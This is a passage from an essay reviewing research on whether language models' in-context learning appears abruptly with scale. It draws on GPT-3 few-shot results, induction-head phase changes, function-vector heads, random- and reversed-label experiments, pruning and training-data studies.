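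Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks trained to reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size when judged by their average error. The same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when judged by how many photographs had an error below a fixed cutoff.

This is strong evidence that all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump, but it does not show that such scoring created all of the jump in GPT-3. The four models have 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They do not include the 13-billion model, where accuracy on two-digit addition rises sharply in the original results. A step between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, would be hard to see with these four points.

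A rough calculation from the original three-digit addition scores suggests that exact-match scoring explains much of the jump, but perhaps not all of it. If each answer had three digits and errors were independent, the chance of getting one digit right would be the cube root of the exact-match score. That comes to 0.11 for the smallest model, 0.21 at 6.7 billion parameters, 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. These estimates rise far more gradually than the original scores, which go from under 1 percent to 80 percent, but they still turn sharply upward after 6.7 billion. The assumptions are crude, since GPT-3's tokens are not single digits, some sums have four digits, and a mistake in carrying can make more than one digit wrong.

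Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of those reported are products of the analysis. They accept that some abilities might appear abruptly because of a break in the power law that describes the loss, and that the best scoring rule depends on what people want from a model. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for an answer with four of its five digits right, so the jump in exact-match accuracy is what matters to them, even if it was predictable.

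The GPT-3 results contain one case where a change in the effect of examples still appears under a smoother measure than accuracy. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues report both accuracy and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity is smoother because it can improve gradually, without having to cross a threshold.

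| LAMBADA | Accuracy, without → with examples | Perplexity, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 42.7 → 22.0 | 18.6 → 165 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 → 57.0 | 5.4 → 7.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 → 78.1 | 4.6 → 2.9 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 → 86.4 | 3.0 → 1.9 |

Examples make the smallest model much worse and the larger ones better, on both measures. By the rule that Wei and colleagues apply to prompting techniques, the benefit from examples would count as emergent, starting at around one or two billion parameters. The trend is slightly uneven, because the 760-million model gains a little accuracy from examples and the 1.3-billion model loses some. The gain then stops growing, with 11 points of accuracy at 2.7 billion parameters and 10 at 175 billion.

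The prompt format probably accounts for part of this. Only the prompts with examples present each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, so a small model that fails to recognise the exercise does worse than one that continues the text. A single example lowers accuracy at every size, and Brown and colleagues suggest that all the models need several before they recognise the pattern.

### Newer models that gain less from examples

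In GPT-3, the gain from examples usually grows with the number of parameters. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, a small preprint by Dwivedi and Soni (July 2026), found something close to the reverse. It tested five inexpensive instruction-tuned models on sorting 200 news articles into four categories, with zero to eight examples in the prompt, and measured F1, a classification score that runs from 0 to 1.

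| Model | No examples | Best score with examples | Worst score with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The weakest model gained by far the most from examples, and the model that was best without examples did worse with any number of them. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash Lite improved modestly, but their gains were not statistically significant. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the effect of examples is "not predictable from model scale alone".

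The Llama model with 8 billion parameters may have gained more than the one with 70 billion because it could already sort news but did not reply in the required form until it saw an example. Dwivedi and Soni favour this explanation, which is more likely than the smaller model being a far better in-context learner. The same problem arose with Word in Context. The larger model could do the task from the instruction, so it had little to gain.

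It is less clear why examples hurt the larger model. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples prompt it to deliberate when it would otherwise just name the category. There are simpler possible explanations in the test's design. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four categories has no example, which may steer a model away from it. The scoring also greatly affected the results. Their first scoring program could not read 76 percent of the 70-billion-parameter model's replies to prompts with five examples and gave it an F1 of 0.26, which rose to 0.79 after they corrected the program. The corrected version takes the first category name it finds, so it still marks a reply wrong if the reply mentions another category before choosing the right one.

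One dataset and one fixed selection of examples cannot support a general claim about size. The five models also come from different families and generations, and two have no published parameter count, so the study doesn't isolate size as the GPT-3 series does. But it does show a problem with using the gain to measure in-context learning, which even a much larger study would have. An instruction-tuned model already scores high without examples because of its further training, so subtracting that score can make in-context learning seem to shrink as models improve.

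The problem is worse if Lu and colleagues are right about implicit in-context learning. On their hypothesis, an instruction-tuned model uses the same mechanism whether it receives an instruction or examples, so the subtraction removes part of what it is supposed to measure. A small gain in such a model would then not show that its in-context learning is weak, and a falling gain across newer models would not be evidence against premise 2. The older results are more useful for testing that premise, because GPT-3's word puzzles were tasks that base models could barely do without examples.

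## Induction heads and sudden change during training

GPT-3's few-shot scores come from finished models, so they can't show when a model learns to use its prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They found that the models gain much of this ability in one short stretch, just as a particular mechanism forms inside them. They call this abrupt change in behaviour a phase change. This finding is the obvious evidence for the view that in-context learning appears suddenly.

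### How an induction head works

GPT-3, like nearly all large language models, is a transformer, a network that processes text in a series of layers. The layers contain attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information to that position, mostly from the best matches.

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token B came after token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely as the next token:

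`[A][B] … [A] → [B]`

Given the text "Ada Byron met Ada", with each word as one token, an induction head predicts "Byron" next. It depends on an earlier head that marks each token with the token before it.

| Position | Token | Mark added by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | none |
| 2 | Byron | "comes after Ada" |
| 3 | met | "comes after Byron" |
| 4 | Ada | "comes after met" |

At position 4, where the current token is "Ada", the induction head searches for a position marked "comes after Ada". It finds position 2, copies the token there and raises the probability of "Byron". The two heads have to be in different layers because the marks must be in place before the induction head can search for them. Without the marks, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the "Byron" at position 2 and the "Ada" at position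 4 have no information in common, so the induction head can't match them.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a prompt in which a random sequence of tokens appears twice. The model can't use phrases remembered from training to predict the repetition, so a head that predicts it must be copying from the prompt.

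Strict copying does not seem enough to learn a task. In the prompt "hot -> cold, tall -> short, early ->", the last token is an arrow, and the earlier arrows were followed by "cold" and "short", so a strict copier would predict one of those words instead of "late". Olsson and colleagues propose that some induction heads use a looser version of the copying rule, in which the head finds something earlier in the text that is similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what followed it. They found examples in a model with 13 billion parameters. When a sentence was given in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Another head was tested on a list of invented items labelled with category numbers. "July bird" and "March fish" (a month and an animal) were labelled 0, and "blue pear"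 (a colour and a fruit) was labelled 3. When the model had to predict a label, this head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier items from the correct category.

Both heads also passed the test with random tokens, so they were induction heads by the strict definition. The list is a small few-shot task, which makes it plausible that induction heads help with such tasks. But a few hand-picked heads don't show how much of a model's few-shot learning comes from heads like them.

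### The phase change

To follow in-context learning through training, Olsson and colleagues needed a measure that did not depend on any particular task. They used the fact that text becomes easier to predict as a model sees more of it. Their in-context learning score is the model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th:

score = *L*(500) − *L*(50).

The loss is lower at the 500th token, so the score is negative, and a larger drop means more in-context learning. The score is measured in nats, and a drop of *d* nats means the model typically gives the correct token *e*^*d* times as much probability.

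Early in training, the drop in loss from position 50 to position 500 was less than 0.15 nats, so the correct token was at most about 1.16 times as probable at the later position. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the drop grew to about 0.4 nats, a factor of 1.5 in probability, and then stayed there. In the smallest models, the change came at 1 to 3 billion tokens. In the large models, it happened entirely within the first 1 or 2 percent of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss, which averages over every kind of token, had a visible bump.

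This change is abrupt even when measured by loss, which falls with every small improvement in a prediction. All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blame for many sudden jumps, therefore can't explain it.

Models with only one layer never went through it. They formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning at any point. This is what one would expect if induction heads were responsible, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to make induction heads possible in a single layer. An attention head finds earlier positions by their keys, which are lists of numbers that describe what is there. In the altered models, each key includes some of the key before it:

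new *k*ⱼ = *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. Every position now carries a trace of its predecessor, so the model no longer needs a separate head to add the marks. With this change, one-layer models did go through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. It is hard to see why that would happen if induction heads had merely formed at the same time as some unrelated improvement.

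Olsson and colleagues also switched off heads one at a time in the small models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning, as measured by the score, came from induction heads. Ordinary transformers also have layers called MLPs, which process each position separately. In small models with MLPs, induction heads clearly contributed to in-context learning, but the researchers couldn't establish that they accounted for most of it, because heads and MLPs can interact.

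The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is weaker for large models, where it would matter most. Olsson and colleagues did not switch off heads in their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, because the computation required rises steeply with size. They had only about 15 snapshots of each large model in training, against 200 for each small one, so they could not tell as precisely whether two changes happened together. They also suggest another explanation, that the phase change is the point at which a model learns to combine its layers in general. Induction heads would then be only one result of the change, and in a large model the others might contribute more to in-context learning.

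### Training data and model size

The phase change is abrupt during one model's training, but the relocation objection is about the difference between small and large models. Olsson and colleagues found a drop of about 0.4 nats in everything from a tiny two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters, so a plot of the finished models' scores against parameter count would have no jump and hardly any slope. The only step is between one layer and two, and no language model in practical use has just one layer.

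The number of parameters makes no clear difference to the timing either. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) examined models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters and found that size did not help predict when induction heads would form. The timing depended on how much text a model processes at a time, and the paper gives a formula relating the two. When the stretches of text were 16 tokens or shorter, the heads did not form within a billion tokens of training. Other studies put their formation as early as 64 million tokens, so the window of 2.5 to 5 billion is specific to the way Olsson and colleagues trained their models.

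A score that doesn't grow with model size is puzzling, because GPT-3's few-shot performance usually improved with size. Olsson and colleagues were also surprised, and found that other choices of position gave much the same result. The explanation seems to be that large models predict better at every position but gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. For example, if a small model's loss falls from 4.0 at the 50th token to 3.6 at the 500th, and a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1, both drop by 0.4 even though the large model is far better throughout. The large model's improvement is probably also harder to achieve, because it has already made the easy gains.

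The constant score is therefore poor evidence that few-shot learning doesn't grow with size. The score starts at the 50th token, and a prompt with a few short examples may end before then. Premise 2, that small models lack the capacity and large ones have it, is false for the kind of in-context learning the score measures, but it could still be true of learning tasks from examples.

The phase change still gives the objection some support, because training data is also part of scale. In Olsson and colleagues' set-up, a model has no induction heads after training on 100 million tokens but has them after 10 billion. If scale means data, this fits Wei and colleagues' one-line definition of emergence. The change is also abrupt, so at least one part of in-context learning appears suddenly.

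But the threshold is much too low to explain the jumps that started the debate. Each GPT-3 model was trained on 300 billion tokens, 60 times the upper end of the window. Even the smallest model, which could hardly add two-digit numbers, had almost certainly formed its induction heads long before training ended. Something else must explain why the model with 13 billion parameters was so much better at arithmetic than the one with 6.7 billion.

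The comparison in compute is similar. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore reaches 5 billion tokens after about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, while GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²². A model with 13 million parameters reaches the same number of tokens after only 4 × 10¹⁷. The compute needed for the phase change differs a thousandfold between these two models, so the change has no fixed compute threshold.

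The phase change is also too predictable to count as emergent. Someone who had seen it in a few small models could have roughly predicted when it would happen in a much larger one trained on similar text with similar settings.

### Gradual parts and a sudden whole

Smaller, more controlled experiments suggest why induction heads form so suddenly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model on sequences of pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labeled characters, then repeated one of them, and the model had to label the repeated character. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could find the answer only in the context. For a while it was right half the time, because it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but not which one. Then its accuracy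 rose rapidly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues identified three parts of the induction mechanism: marking each token with its predecessor, matching the current token to a mark, and copying the label to the output. To find out what had delayed the mechanism, they fixed some parts in their finished form from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. Matching and copying each improved fairly smoothly when the other two parts were already in place. The long delay and sudden rise appeared when the model had to learn the parts together.

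They explain this with a toy model in which success depends on a product of three quantities. A version with single numbers is enough to show the effect. Suppose that training adjusts *a*, *b* and *c* to reduce the error ½(1 − *abc*)². The speed at which *a* grows is then

(1 − *abc*) × *bc*.

If *a*, *b* and *c* all start at 0.1, *a* grows at a speed of about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are already at 1, its initial speed is 0.9, which is 90 times as fast. So while all three are small, they all grow slowly. As they grow, they speed each other up, and the error falls quickly.

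Muşat and colleagues analysed an even simpler two-layer model and proved, under idealised assumptions, that its three parts always develop in the same order. Copying comes first, because an untrained attention head returns an average of everything in the context, and that average includes the right label. Once the model can output what it retrieves, retrieving the right item improves its predictions, so it learns to match. The link from each label to the item before it comes last and forms quickly. When the researchers trained only the three numbers that control these parts, the induction head formed in almost the same way.

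In these models, then, gradual processes can explain a sudden change. Changes to the task also affect the timing in understandable ways. Singh and colleagues found that more kinds of characters slowed matching, while more labels slowed copying. Both studies used tiny networks and tasks that the model could solve only by learning in context. Ordinary text offers many other ways to reduce the loss, so the details may not carry over to large language models.

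### Do induction heads perform few-shot tasks?

The phase change matters to the relocation objection only if models learn from examples through induction heads. One way to test this is to encourage induction heads to form and see whether few-shot performance improves. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with about 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, either on natural text alone or with added snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice. Other versions reversed the second copy or used a mixture of both kinds of snippet. The snippets were common at the start of training and gradually disappeared. Models of the same size were trained with the same amount of compute.

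Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably increased induction activity without consistently improving few-shot performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, models trained with and without the snippets scored almost the same. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or giving the next item in a series, their scores were similar at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained on natural text alone was clearly better.

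This is weaker evidence against induction heads than it seems. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and higher peaks of induction activity than the others, so its better performance is what one would expect if induction heads help. The benchmark averages rose only from 22.7 to 24.2 percent as the natural-text models became almost eight times larger, so they might not reflect a modest improvement in few-shot learning. The snippets also replaced natural text, which made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary language and could have hidden a benefit.

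Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction heads from the finished models. In those trained on natural text alone, this lowered scores on the simple tasks by 15 to 23 percent of their value. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered the two larger models' scores by about 4 percent but raised the smallest model's score by 17 percent, so the measurements are noisy. They cite a similar result by Crosbie and Shutova, in which removing a small share of induction heads reduced the benefit of examples on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32 percent.

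Removal experiments are weaker evidence that induction heads perform few-shot tasks than they appear, because the heads that copy may also be doing something else. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact summary of the task that the examples illustrate. Adding such a summary to a model's computation can make the model do the task even without useful examples. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. If the right answer became much more probable, the head was carrying information about the task.

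Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads were mostly different heads, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. This overlap distorts simple removal experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads without accounting for the overlap, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they disabled random heads. When they left intact the induction heads that were also strong function-vector heads, disabling the rest did no more damage than disabling random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy a great deal, even when they left the strongest induction heads intact.

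The overlap could also account for much of what Sabry and Belz found, since they did not separate the two kinds of head. It does not contradict the experiments of Olsson and colleagues, whose strongest evidence comes from very small models and uses a different measure. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, and induction heads mattered relatively less as models grew. For the in-context learning score, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in most of the models. The score and few-shot accuracy therefore measure different abilities, though people call both in-context learning.

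Function-vector heads also develop differently. In the seven models for which Yin and Steinhardt had training snapshots, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and soon levelled off. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and grew stronger until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads formed and kept rising gradually. With only eight snapshots per model, a brief jump could have gone unnoticed. But most of the improvement came after the first few percent of training, so few-shot learning did not arrive with the phase change. The objector therefore can't use the abruptness of the phase change to argue that few-shot learning is abrupt.

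Induction heads may still be a necessary stage in the development of function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and gradually lost their copying behaviour, but they saw no head change in the other direction. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Blocking induction heads during training would test this, but they leave that to future work. If they are right, few-shot learning would depend on the abrupt formation of induction heads early in training, even though most of its growth comes later.

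These results only hint at a threshold in model size. Function-vector heads were very weak in the model with 70 million parameters, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that this model may be too small to develop them, which would fit premise 2. But the heads were also weak in Llama 2, which has 100 times as many parameters, and their strength did not clearly vary with size across the 12 models.

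## Which forms of in-context learning depend on model size

The fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token is about the same in small and large models, while few-shot scores usually rise with the number of parameters. Researchers call both "in-context learning", and they use the name for at least five things that a model can do with its prompt:

| What the model does | Example |
|---|---|
| Copies a pattern | Predicts "Byron" after the second "Ada" because "Byron" followed the first |
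| Predicts text better as the context grows | Has a lower loss at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th |
| Recognises a familiar task | Sees film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and judges the next one as it learned to in training |
| Learns a new mapping from inputs to labels | Sees good reviews labelled "foo" and bad ones labelled "bar", and labels the next one accordingly |
| Follows examples that contradict its training | Sees good reviews labelled "negative" and gives the next good one that label |

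Premise 2, that small models lack in-context learning and large ones have it, is false if in-context learning means copying or predicting better with more context. Olsson and colleagues found both abilities in a model with two layers. Greater size also doesn't produce every kind of copying. When Sabry and Belz added reversed sequences to the training text, they found almost no sign of attention heads that copy backwards, whether the model had 130 million parameters or 1 billion.

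### Recognising a familiar task

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models learn a task from the examples in their prompts. If they do, wrong labels should ruin their performance. The study gave each example a label drawn at random from the permitted ones. It used six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and usually 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

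Other changes to the examples reduced performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from unrelated text usually reduced it by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples seem mainly to show the model what kind of text to expect and which answers are allowed, and the model then does the task using what it learned in training.

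Random labels are a fairly mild test, because about half of them will be correct by chance when there are only two options. When every label was wrong, GPT-J's performance on classification fell by nearly 10 percent, but on multiple choice it kept 97 percent of the benefit of having examples. Some models were no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could hardly hurt them, and Min and colleagues give those results less weight. They tested GPT-3 on only six of the 26 datasets, so there is less evidence for the largest model. Later models appear to depend more on the labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse when the labels were reversed.

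Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning one. If a model only recognises the task, its prediction depends on which inputs and which labels appear in the examples, but not on how they are paired:

*p*(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = *p*(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ}).

Here *x* is the new input, *y* its label, and *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the inputs and labels of the examples. Random labels remove the pairing between inputs and labels but keep everything else, so accuracy with random labels measures recognition. Pan and colleagues measured it on 16 classification datasets with base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. The OPT models, made by Meta, ranged from 350 million to 66 billion parameters in these tests. Accuracy was roughly the same at every size. With eight examples, the GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters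 beat guessing by about 10 points, and the OPT model of that size beat it by about 5.

So premise 2 is also false for task recognition, at least in ordinary classification. It is less certain whether recognition improves with size. If larger models also learn more from how inputs are paired with labels, random labels will mislead them more, which could hide an improvement in recognition.

This counts against the relocation objection, but it also makes the reduction harder to defend. A model that only recognises a task from the examples could already do it, so Lu and colleagues' comparison of examples to brief training doesn't fit. The comparison fits only when the model learns something new from the examples, and model size matters more in those cases.

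### Learning new labels

Pan and colleagues measured this kind of learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removing every description of the task from the prompt. They drew a new assignment of symbols to labels for each test question, because a model may have learned in training to associate 0 with "negative". Small models scored about the same however many examples they had. Large models did much better, and more examples improved their scores further. With 16 examples, the 66-billion-parameter OPT model and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model were as accurate with arbitrary labels as with the usual ones. Pan and colleagues describe learning a new mapping as "an emergent ability of large models".

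Scores rose faster with size on easy tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, than on natural language inference. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found similar differences between tasks when they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Their PaLM results are the most useful for isolating size, because the three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had the same training data and procedure. On RTE, a test of natural language inference, the two smaller versions scored close to chance and the largest scored well above it. On hate speech detection, the rise came between 8 and 62 billion parameters. On four of the seven datasets, including two about sentiment, even small models beat chance with few examples.

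For the models and sizes tested, Premise 2 is therefore true of learning new labels on some tasks and false on others. These results are weak evidence about whether the ability appears abruptly, because each PaLM model has about eight or nine times as many parameters as the one before. Each score also comes from only 100 questions. On a two-way choice, chance alone moves the score by about 5 points either way, enough to hide a weak ability in the smaller models.

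It is also debatable how much a model learns when it labels good reviews "foo". It may already be able to tell good reviews from bad ones and need the examples only to learn the new labels. Pan and colleagues admit that models may map the pattern in the examples to a concept from training, in which case the test measures a more advanced form of recognition.

A task without familiar concepts avoids this problem. Jerry Wei and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex models points that each consisted of 16 whole numbers. A hidden linear rule divided the points into two classes, and the model had to classify a new point after seeing 16 examples of each class. The largest model beat guessing by 19 percentage points and the smaller ones by at most 9. This looks like real learning that improves with size, but OpenAI had not published the sizes of the Codex models, and the models may also differ in other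 ways.

### Labels that contradict training

Reversed labels are harder to follow than arbitrary ones because they contradict what the model learned in training. Jerry Wei and colleagues gradually reversed the labels in the examples on six two-way classification tasks, but scored the answers against the correct labels. A model that follows the examples should therefore score below 50 percent when all the labels are reversed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model, fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent, and PaLM fell as low as 31 percent. Small models mostly kept giving the answers they had learned in training.

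The results for GPT-3 fit less well with the claim that this ability depends on size. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 only dropped to about 50 percent accuracy. It stopped giving its usual answers but did not adopt the reversed ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues deal with this by counting every GPT-3 model as "small", since they all behaved like small models. This is circular, because if a model counts as large only when it follows reversed labels, no large model can fail to follow them.

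Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the test on five tasks with Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models did better with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of reversed labels grew. This pattern was at least as strong in the base versions as in the chat versions. Shi and colleagues conclude that large models can override what they learned in training. But their largest model has less than half as many parameters as the GPT-3 model whose accuracy fell only to chance. Training data may explain the difference, since a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters had about 42 training tokens per parameter, while the largest GPT-3 model had fewer than two.

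To explain why size matters, Shi and colleagues analysed a single simplified attention layer that learns linear regression from examples. Its "size" is the number of features of the input that it can use, *r*. They proved that the best layer of size *r* uses the *r* features that vary most and ignores the rest. If training used long prompts, its error on a new prompt is approximately

error ≈ *U* + [(*r* + 1)*S* + *rU* + *rσ*²] / *M*,

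where *M* is the number of examples in the prompt and *σ*² the amount of random noise in their labels. *S* is the part of the true signal that lies in the features the layer uses, and *U* is the part it misses. A larger *r* can reduce *U*, but it also lets in more noise.

Suppose two features carry the whole signal, so that *U* is 0 and *S* is 1, and the prompt has 16 examples. Without label noise, the error is 0.19 for a layer that uses only those two features and 0.69 for one that uses ten. If *σ*² is 1, the errors are 0.31 and 1.31, so the same noise adds five times as much error in the larger layer. The effect grows steadily with *r*, so nothing appears at a threshold in this model. A second analysis, which measures size by the number of attention heads, gives a similar result.

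This explains why a few wrong labels might harm larger models' performance more, but it doesn't explain how larger models follow labels that are all reversed. Reversing every label in linear regression only changes the sign of the rule. The training tasks contain both signs equally often, so a layer of any size would learn the reversed rule just as well as the original. To follow reversed labels, a language model has to override its learned association between "positive" and good, and this set-up has no equivalent of that association.

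Instruction tuning also made reversed labels harder to follow. Even with every label reversed, none of the Flan-PaLM models, which are instruction-tuned versions of PaLM, scored below random guessing, although the largest has 540 billion parameters. But they were better than PaLM at learning the labels "foo" and "bar". With those labels, the version with 8 billion parameters beat the base model of the same size by 9.6 points and almost matched the base model with 62 billion. A model can get better at learning new labels while getting worse at following reversed ones, which is a good reason to treat these as separate abilities.

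### What survives when a model shrinks

These experiments compared models trained at different sizes. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, also shrank finished models by pruning, or removing the weights that matter least to the output. They pruned four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and recorded how much they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5 percent of its original value.

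| Task | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from memory (two datasets) | 30% and 40% |
| Answering questions with a supporting passage in the prompt (two datasets) | 50% and 60% |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts the training data | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule or a small neural network from examples | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from examples | 70% |

Memory for facts deteriorated well before the ability to use the prompt. The last two rows of the table are the best evidence about learning, because their prompts contained only numbers and the numbers' classes. Each point had four coordinates, and each prompt had 32 examples. Jin and colleagues made the linear task harder by adding coordinates and found that heavily pruned models still did almost as well as the originals.

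Contradictory passages and reversed labels both conflict with what the model learned, but the results for the two need not conflict, because the tasks differ. A model can answer from a passage by finding the relevant sentence and copying from it, while reversed labels require it to work out a rule and apply it to new text. Pruning even improved the largest OPT model's accuracy on the contradictory passages by 9.7 percent, perhaps because it weakened the model's memory of the conflicting facts.

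Jin and colleagues go too far when they present their findings as the opposite of the suggestion by Brown and colleagues that in-context learning might benefit strongly from scale. Removing 60 to 70 percent of the weights makes a model only about three times smaller, whereas the largest GPT-3 model has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest. A pruned model also keeps weights it learned while training at full size, which a model that was small from the start might never have learned.

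Their comparison of separately trained OPT models avoids that last problem, since all of them saw the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced recall of facts by more than 5 percent, while performance on questions with a supporting passage fell by no more than 5 percent down to 6.7 billion. However, the 30-billion model is less than five times the size of the 6.7-billion one.

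The 5 percent limit is also looser than it sounds when guessing already gives a high score. On a two-way task, a fall from 60 percent to 57 is within the limit but removes 30 percent of the model's advantage over guessing. Even so, the contrast with memory matters for the relocation objection because the reduction includes memory as well as in-context learning. If memory is more sensitive to size, some of the growth in few-shot scores may come from what larger models remember, and that part would not be evidence that in-context learning emerges.

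### Whether a large model is necessary

Small transformers can learn new labels from examples if their training data favors it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 12 layers, each only 64 numbers wide. Excluding a separate network that processed the images, the model had about 600,000 parameters by a common estimate, roughly 200 times fewer than the smallest GPT-3 model.

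The model saw eight pictures of handwritten characters with their labels and had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or look for a matching character in the prompt. For the test, Chan and colleagues used characters the model had never seen and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so the model could find the answer only in the prompt.

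Whether the model learned in context depended on the data. It did when the characters came in bursts, with the same one appearing several times in a sequence, and when there were many different characters, each rare. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning, and so did giving each character several possible labels. Ordinary text is similar, since a name that is rare overall may appear many times on one page. Word frequency in language also falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so the tenth most common word is about a tenth as frequent as the most common one. When character frequencies followed that pattern, the same model memorised the common characters and learned the rare ones from the prompt.

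This shows that a model can learn new labels in context without a large number of parameters. The task is easy, though, because the model has to match a character to another person's drawing of it and copy the label. That is closer to what an induction head does than to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Harder mappings may still need a large model, or small language models may fail at them because they have to learn so much else from the same text.

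Size is not sufficient either, as the reversed-label results for GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM showed. Architecture also matters. Chan and colleagues gave recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, the same training data, depth and number of parameters as transformers, but none did better than chance at learning from the prompt.

More training can remove in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran a similar experiment for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as the original. In-context learning rose and then faded as the model came to rely on memorised labels, while the training loss kept falling. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect, and a version with 18 layers peaked lower than one with 12. Training on more kinds of characters slowed the fading, and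 a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

If "scale" means the amount of training, this ability is present at a moderate scale and absent at a large one, the reverse of premise 2. But the model saw the same 32,000 pictures with the same labels repeatedly, and the test gave familiar characters new labels. The fading may therefore show only that the model came to rely on memorised labels over the prompt when the two conflicted. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) derives both the rise and the fading from simple properties of the training data, even when the data is unlimited. Language models may avoid this fading because ordinary text keeps introducing names and topics too rare to memorise. In the language models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, few-shot accuracy kept rising during training.

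Competition inside a model may also explain why models of similar size differ. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that recognising tasks and learning new ones compete during training, and that models with stronger competition did worse at in-context learning. Two small models, combined to draw on both abilities, outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

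## How large a model must be to follow instructions

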